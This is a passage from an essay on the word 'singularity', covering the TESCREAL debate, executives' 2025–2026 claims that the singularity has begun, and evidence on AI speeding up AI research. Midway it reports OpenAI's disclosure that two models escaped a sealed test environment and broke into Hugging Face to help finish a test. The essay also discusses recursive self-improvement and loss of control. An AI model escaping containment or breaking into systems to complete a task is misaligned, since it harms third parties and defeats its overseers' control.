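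The effect of the ideas is also hard to separate from that of profit. Torres acknowledges that Microsoft and Google want to make money but considers the ideologies just as important. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* instead calls effective altruism and effective accelerationism a thin philosophical veneer over the industry's "same old impulses". Companies would race to build better AI on either account, so the race isn't evidence for one over the other. The founding of small, unprofitable groups such as the Singularity Institute is better evidence for Torres, since their founders weren't trying to get rich.

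Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a defined task, because they know what it should and should not do, but that nobody can write such a test for AGI, which is meant to do everything. They therefore urge researchers to work on "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols". They add that companies talk about future catastrophe partly to avoid responsibility for the harm their products already do. The argument about testing is the strongest part of the paper, and it does not depend on the history of eugenics. A reader could still object that testers can learn a lot about a general system by trying it on many tasks.

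### One movement or several

In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, the most detailed published reply, Ozy Brennan agrees that the label can help outsiders. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree bitterly about AI, but both assume that the future will soon get very strange, that human minds are not unique, and that intelligence should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant would notice how much the two parties have in common, and "liberal democracy" would be a useful name for it.

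Brennan objects that Torres treats these shared assumptions as a shared ideology, as if anyone who held one of the seven beliefs held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also argues that longtermists and Torres disagree mainly about facts. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI more than about climate change, whatever their view of future generations.

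Torres had anticipated some of this and argued that "doomers" and accelerationists take opposite sides within a single worldview. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's institute, DAIR, quotes Torres as saying that the futures imagined by effective altruists and effective accelerationists are "more or less identical". The dispute is therefore partly about whether to group people by the future they hope for or by what they want governments to do now.

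| | Advanced AI today | Long-term hope |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | Build it faster | Many billions of people, settling other planets |
| Yudkowsky | Halt it indefinitely | A civilisation that reaches the stars |
| Torres | Halt it, perhaps permanently | Humility towards nature, with lower birth rates |

Andreessen and Yudkowsky have similar hopes, but Yudkowsky's policy views are much closer to Torres's, as Brennan's account of Torres's proposals shows. Both are valid ways to group them, but a legislator deciding whether to restrict AI needs to know about their policies. On policy, the acronym groups Yudkowsky with an opponent, Andreessen, and leaves out an ally, Torres.

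Writers also disagree about what the singularitarian part of the acronym means. Torres defines singularitarianism as the idea that the singularity will help to bring about a utopia, while Brennan defines it as the belief that people will create a superhuman intelligence in the medium-term future. Somebody who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone hardly fits Torres's definition, whereas Brennan's includes even a sceptic such as Toby Walsh.

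Two other critics object from the left. James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh compare the theory to a conspiracy theory. They argue that each of the seven philosophies has a progressive wing that Gebru and Torres ignore, and that condemning all of them discourages people on the left from thinking about the future. They made the case again in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), whose topics included the limits of "bourgeois futurism". Their objection separates an interest in radical technology from the politics of the people who currently pay for it.

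Andreessen took the label as a joke or a compliment. According to Torres, his Twitter profile for a while described him as a "TESCREAList".

### Criticism in 2025 and 2026

Some AI ethics researchers soon used the acronym to question whether AI alignment was a legitimate field. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes their argument that this set of ideas undermined the field's moral and intellectual standing. Later writers used the acronym in several different ways.

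Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) relied on Torres for its account of what technology leaders believe. *Whose Safety?* (Ahmed et al., 2026) objects that the promised utopia is presented as freeing all of humanity but rests on an idea of the human that leaves out Black and other marginalized people. It also argues that fear of apocalypse drives believers to build AGI before anyone else does, rather than stopping them from building it. This describes some company founders well, but not the people who have spent years asking everyone to stop building AGI.

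*Professional Philosophy in the Age of Neoreaction*, a philosopher's post on the blog It's Her Factory, goes furthest, treating TESCREAL and the Dark Enlightenment as two forms of the same reactionary philosophy, one closer to the analytic tradition and the other to the continental. By this classification, an academic who uses the word "singularity" risks association with Land's contempt for equality, even if the academic's argument, like Chalmers's, has no political premises.

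Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, is more interested in the ideas. He complains that AGI, superintelligence and the singularity are so vague that they leave room for any claim, from "cataclysmic alarmism to deistic techno-utopianism". Given how technology companies behave now, he doubts they would share their wealth and power with everyone. This is a reasonable objection to the promise of abundance, but it doesn't affect whether machines will improve themselves.

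Even Grba, a hostile critic, takes Kurzweil's optimism to be part of what the word means. He describes the singularity as a point at which human and machine intelligence merge in a "benevolent co-evolution", and he cites Vinge's 1993 paper among the sources of the idea, although that paper is a warning.

### Why the hopeful meaning won

The singularity has not always been a techno-optimist idea. Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, three of the people who did most to develop it, all warned of catastrophe.

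Kurzweil reached far more readers than Vinge, and he described a future they could want. Singularity University then marketed the word to executives, who were unlikely to pay to hear that their companies and the rest of humanity would soon be irrelevant. Even the institute that worried most about AI invited Kurzweil to speak at all seven of its Summits.

The worried writers also stopped using the word. Suppose 50 hopeful and 50 fearful people write about the singularity. If 40 of the fearful writers and 10 of the hopeful ones switch to other terms, 40 of the 50 who still use the word are hopeful. The word now looks more optimistic, although nobody has changed their mind about the future. Something like this happened after 2012, when the Singularity Institute looked for a new name and Bostrom chose other terms. These changes strengthened the utopian associations that both wanted to avoid.

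Critics then kept the hopeful meaning in circulation. Many readers of the TESCREAL literature first met "singularitarianism" in a list of ideologies favoured by billionaires, where it stood for a promise of utopia. They could not have learned the word from Andreessen's manifesto, which does not use it.

### Whether politics should decide

A term's political associations can be a good reason to avoid it in some settings, such as Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. A writer who wants officials from both parties to read a report on AI might sensibly avoid the term too.

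Avoiding a term because of its political associations is a bad general rule for scholars. Whether machine intelligence will grow explosively does not depend on who asks. Biologists kept the word "evolution" when people used it to defend ruthless competition, because it had a meaning they could test and agree on. If political associations were enough to disqualify a term, any sufficiently loud movement could deprive researchers of a word by adopting it.

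The case for dropping a word is stronger when its definition includes a political judgement. Under Torres's definition of "singularitarianism", for instance, an economist cannot ask whether singularitarians are right without also asking whether the result would be a utopia. Nordhaus's definition avoids this problem, because growth can pass 20 per cent a year under any government and whether its effects are good or bad. Scholars can avoid it too by choosing a definition like his, provided that their readers pay attention to it.

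Replacing the word also helps only temporarily. The AI Now Institute reports that an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to a system's ability to produce $100 billion in profits, so AGI, the leading replacement, has a commercial meaning that few researchers would choose. "Existential risk", the term scholars of human extinction use for their subject, comes first in the manifesto's list of names for what Andreessen calls a "demoralization campaign". If scholars dropped the term for that reason, they would be letting him decide their vocabulary.

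## Company leaders who say the singularity has begun

In 2026 the heads of three AI companies said, in different words, that the singularity was close or had already begun. They were Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now competes with it; and Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, now part of Google, and spoke at the Singularity Summit in 2010. All three can see what unreleased systems do, which gives their claims some weight, but their companies also sell AI, which gives them a financial interest in making such claims.

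### Altman's essay of 2025

In June 2025 Altman opened his blog post *The Gentle Singularity* with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Both terms come from older writing about superintelligence. An event horizon is supposed to hide whatever lies beyond it, but Altman went on to predict that systems would find novel insights in 2026, that robots would do tasks in the real world in 2027, and that people would still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s.

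Altman also wrote that the singularity happens "bit by bit", along "one smooth curve" that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Kevin Kelly had made the same point as an objection to Kurzweil, but Altman offered it as reassurance. If every point on the curve looks the same, however, none of them can be a horizon that anyone has passed.

He made a more careful claim about research, which was that AI was already helping people build better AI. He thought that doing a decade's research in a year or a month would obviously change the rate of progress. He granted that this was not a system rewriting its own code without help, and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also described two other loops: income from AI pays for more data centres, and robots might one day run the supply chains that build more robots and chip factories.

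The forecast for 2026 was right, since AI systems have made original discoveries in mathematics. But at the time, readers argued mostly about Altman's motives. Fortune (2025) reported that some people accused him of shameless hype. It also inferred from his essay's title that he expected a fairly slow takeoff. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Altman was trying to convince people everything would be fine, when by default it would not be. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, published in the pro-growth newsletter fasterplease, supports the future he described but also treats the essay as persuasion, starting with a title that makes superintelligence sound manageable.

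### Musk and Hassabis

Musk made a bolder claim in January 2026, on a podcast with Peter Diamandis, the co-founder of Singularity University. "We have entered the technological singularity," he said, according to LaPresse (2026). He compared it to an event horizon, a point of no return, and promised an era of abundance in which Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, would be the most important product ever. *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (Ma, 2026) reports that within weeks he described a website where AI agents talk to one another as the beginning of the singularity, although he had said in January that it had already begun.

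Electrek (2026) compared such statements with Musk's record. In 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025, and when that failed he changed the date to 2026. Meanwhile, Tesla's sales were falling for a second year. A bad record does not make his latest claim false, but Musk gave no way to check it. He cited exponential growth, but no point on an exponential curve marks the start of a singularity.

Hassabis closed Google's developer conference in May by saying that people were at "the foothills of the singularity". He told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, that he had debated the line "back and forth" beforehand and that for him the word "means the era that we're in". The claim can hardly be false on that definition, but "foothills" suggests an era that people are approaching rather than one they are already in.

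A few days later, he said in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) that he had chosen terms that were "a little bit provocative" so that governments, economists and the public would prepare. He expected AGI around 2030, possibly in 2029, and called the present stage "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents make engineers more productive but systems do not improve on their own. In June he predicted to an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that in ten years people would realise they had been standing in the foothills.

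Other executives avoid the word. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers "the AI exponential", according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". Huang also profits from enthusiasm about AI, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain who uses the word.

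### "In the singularity"

On 25 July 2026 Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We're now, like, in the singularity." He recalled that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment at lunch without being serious, and said he expected it to be "hugely positive". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test environment, reached the open internet and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to find material that would help them complete the test.

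Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* that Musk wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post about recent advances, including the break-in. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require people to lose control of a system that also set its own goals and sustained itself. The models in the break-in had been pursuing a task that people gave them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

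A simpler reason not to count the break-in as evidence that the singularity has begun is that breaking into a computer does not make a model better at designing models. A laboratory could lose control of a system that never improves, and an intelligence explosion could begin without any security failure. The incident is evidence about OpenAI's security and about what its models will do to finish a task, which both matter regardless of one's view of the singularity.

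In *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, University of Sydney professors Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) attack the claim more directly. They take the word to require a system that repeatedly improves itself and surpasses people. They correctly point out that a language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. But Good's argument only needs a machine that can design a better machine, which it could do without changing itself. Riemer and Peter's stronger objection is that people still start every round of improvement. Axios reported that in August 2026 people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

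In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the psychologist Gary Marcus, a speaker at the 2009 Summit, went through the senses of the word one at a time. He found no age of abundance, no merging of people with machines, and no technology that people could not switch off. For Good's sense, he used ten tasks that a machine as good as the best humans ought to manage, taken from a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and counted at most two that current AI could do. The tasks are a good test of general ability, but a stricter one than an intelligence explosion requires, because a system could fail most of them and still be excellent at AI research. Marcus also complained that no chief executive had defined the word, and thought Hassabis's "foothills" was "safer".

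Bostrom, who had given up the word in 2014, was more sympathetic. In remarks to Business Insider quoted by The Week, he compared the situation to falling into a black hole, where people who cross the event horizon can never return, yet everything seems the same to them. He saw the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, but said that current systems cannot keep learning as they work, so using one is like having a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". The black hole comparison explains why ordinary life in July 2026 did not refute Altman, but it does not support him either, since life would also seem normal to people nowhere near a horizon.

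### "On the eve of the singularity"

By December Altman had shifted to a later date. On a podcast released on 6 December by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, he said "the SF crowd", presumably San Francisco's AI community, was right that "we are on the eve of the singularity". *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he expected the next generation of models, given enough computing power, to invent previously impossible things, from new chips to space elevators.

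| Date | Speaker | Position | What the speaker connected it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Altman | "Past the event horizon" | AI that helps people do AI research |
| January 2026 | Musk | "Entered" | Exponential growth, abundance, a Tesla robot |
| May 2026 | Hassabis | In the "foothills" | Agents and coding tools that have begun to work |
| July 2026 | Altman | "In" | A moment he once discussed only over lunch |
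| July 2026 | Musk | "In" | AI that is superhuman at many things |
| December 2026 | Altman | "On the eve" | Inventions by the next models |

Taken literally, Altman's three statements place the singularity further away as AI improves. A more charitable reading is that he meant a different threshold each time. In December he also discussed full RSI, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, and said he was not very confident that one could "push the button on full RSI" without something going wrong for people. Nobody has started full RSI, so if that is the threshold, "on the eve" may be right and "in" was wrong. But in the same conversation he asked how people were supposed to "live through the singularity" now that AI makes discoveries so quickly, as though it were already under way. Sanders (2026) notes in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that there is no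 agreed measurable threshold.

Altman's attitude had changed more clearly than his timeline. In July he had called some rival companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying". In December he wanted common limits on how fast and how far AI may improve itself, which he said was a hard conclusion for a "natural-born tech accelerationist" to accept. A week earlier he and his colleague Greg Brockman had proposed limiting how much smarter than people AI may become. He did not think the limit had to be permanent, because he expected people to get smarter too. He was speaking to Ben Horowitz, whose partner Marc Andreessen had written in his manifesto that deaths caused by slowing AI are a form of murder.

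Anthropic has also argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI development. According to The Decoder, the company fears that under full recursive self-improvement, rare faults in a system's goals could become more frequent and harder to understand until people lose control. When the heads of AI companies use "singularity" to introduce a call for limits, their usage is closer to Vinge's 1993 warning than to Kurzweil's promise.

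### How much AI speeds up AI research

The claim about AI improving AI is the easiest of these to measure. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote in a risk report that its model Claude produced a "large majority" of the code added to the company's production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Even if AI does a large share of the work, the tasks people still do at the old pace limit how much faster the whole gets done, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks. If AI did half of a laboratory's research instantly, the laboratory would work only twice as fast. Raising AI's share from 90 to 99 per cent would increase the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times, so most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which may be the hardest. According to Benzinga, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but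 not yet twice as fast.

This was more than a year after Altman wrote that scientists were already two or three times as productive. Both statements may be correct, because a researcher who writes code three times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run.

Claude is also getting better at deciding what to try. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This result is more surprising than the amount of code Claude writes, because choosing the next step seemed to be one of the jobs AI was least likely to take over.

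Another measurement is the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, when it learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Pachocki (2026) published the models' losses on a fixed sample of the company's own code in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, hoping that rival laboratories would adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The evaluator METR then analysed 13 of the models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

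A feedback loop could produce such a bend, but so could several other things. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up human research at once, with plenty of spare computing power. If so, the seven-fold figure compares a stall with the catch-up that followed, and the fast rate should fade once the backlog is used up, whereas a strengthening feedback loop would make the curve steeper still.

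The speed-up is also less visible in two broader indexes of capability, which have not broken from their trend as the loss data have. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR, in a note of 5 December, tentatively attributed this discrepancy to differences in how well models use additional output. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and added that loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write programs. A model could therefore become much more useful with no change in its loss.

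Anthropic's models began improving about twice as fast in late 2025, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Many people credit Claude's help with research. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist suspects that the speedup was instead a delayed benefit of training models to reason step by step. The rate of improvement of OpenAI's models had a similar doubling in 2024, when the company introduced this training and AI agents were too weak to help much with research. If AI were strongly accelerating its own development, progress should speed up repeatedly, but each company's progress sped up only once.

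Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He thinks recent evidence greatly strengthens the first link. On the second, he believes extra labour has already about doubled the pace without a shortage of computing power, which rules out the most pessimistic views about bottlenecks but not a later shortage. He now expects AI to fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow.

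AI now contributes to AI research, so a feedback loop exists. The data can't show whether the loop could keep accelerating by itself, because that depends on what happens when the supply of chips stays fixed, and the companies keep buying more.

### Which singularity could have begun

| Sense of the word | What would count | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Faster progress on some chosen measure | True of several measures, but with no starting date |
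| Event horizon | Nobody can say what the next few years will bring | Doubtful; Altman has no confident prediction for 2029, yet he foresees the end of the common cold |
| Intelligence explosion | AI's improvements bring ever faster improvement | A loop exists, of unknown strength |
| Vinge's superhuman minds | Machines far beyond people in general | Only in some fields |
| Kurzweil's merger | People made much more intelligent by joining with machines | No |
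| Nordhaus's threshold | Economic growth above 20 per cent a year | No |
| Mathematical singularity | A quantity that becomes infinite at a finite date | No, and no finite run of data could show one coming |

Altman's July statement is true only in the weakest sense, in which it would also have been true in 2020. His December statement is a reasonable guess about the intelligence explosion. Hassabis's "foothills" fits the evidence about as well as that guess and doesn't commit him to a date.

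### Evidence or advertising

Executives' use of the word could help its reputation. Critics often called Kurzweil an outsider to AI research, but that criticism does not fit Hassabis, who has a Nobel prize for predicting the structures of proteins. The companies have also begun to publish figures that others can check, even though Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss data would show competitors where it stood. When a chief executive asks for limits on his own product, his claims are also harder to dismiss as an ordinary sales pitch.

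Company leaders' talk of the singularity is still partly a sales pitch. A product so powerful that the world must restrain it sounds like a good investment, and limits on every company may benefit one that is already ahead. Axios reports that investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up pursuing self-improving AI. Musk went from discussing the singularity to discussing his robot in one interview, and Hassabis used the word to close more than two hours of product announcements. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) describes many of Altman's statements as more like "hustles" or "pitches" than attempts to speak thoughtfully about the future.

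The case that company leaders use "singularity" for promotion is stronger, mainly because of where they use it. Altman, Musk and Hassabis say it on podcasts, social media and stage. By contrast, Kaplan writes "recursive self-improvement" when he discusses what Anthropic must avoid, and Davidson asks about an "intelligence explosion". The executives have made "singularity" familiar again, but they haven't given researchers who measure AI progress a reason to adopt it.

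Hassabis told Axios in May that his economist friends were still not taking AI seriously enough. The economist Nordhaus had taken the singularity seriously years before, but to test for it he first had to choose a growth rate that would count as a singularity.
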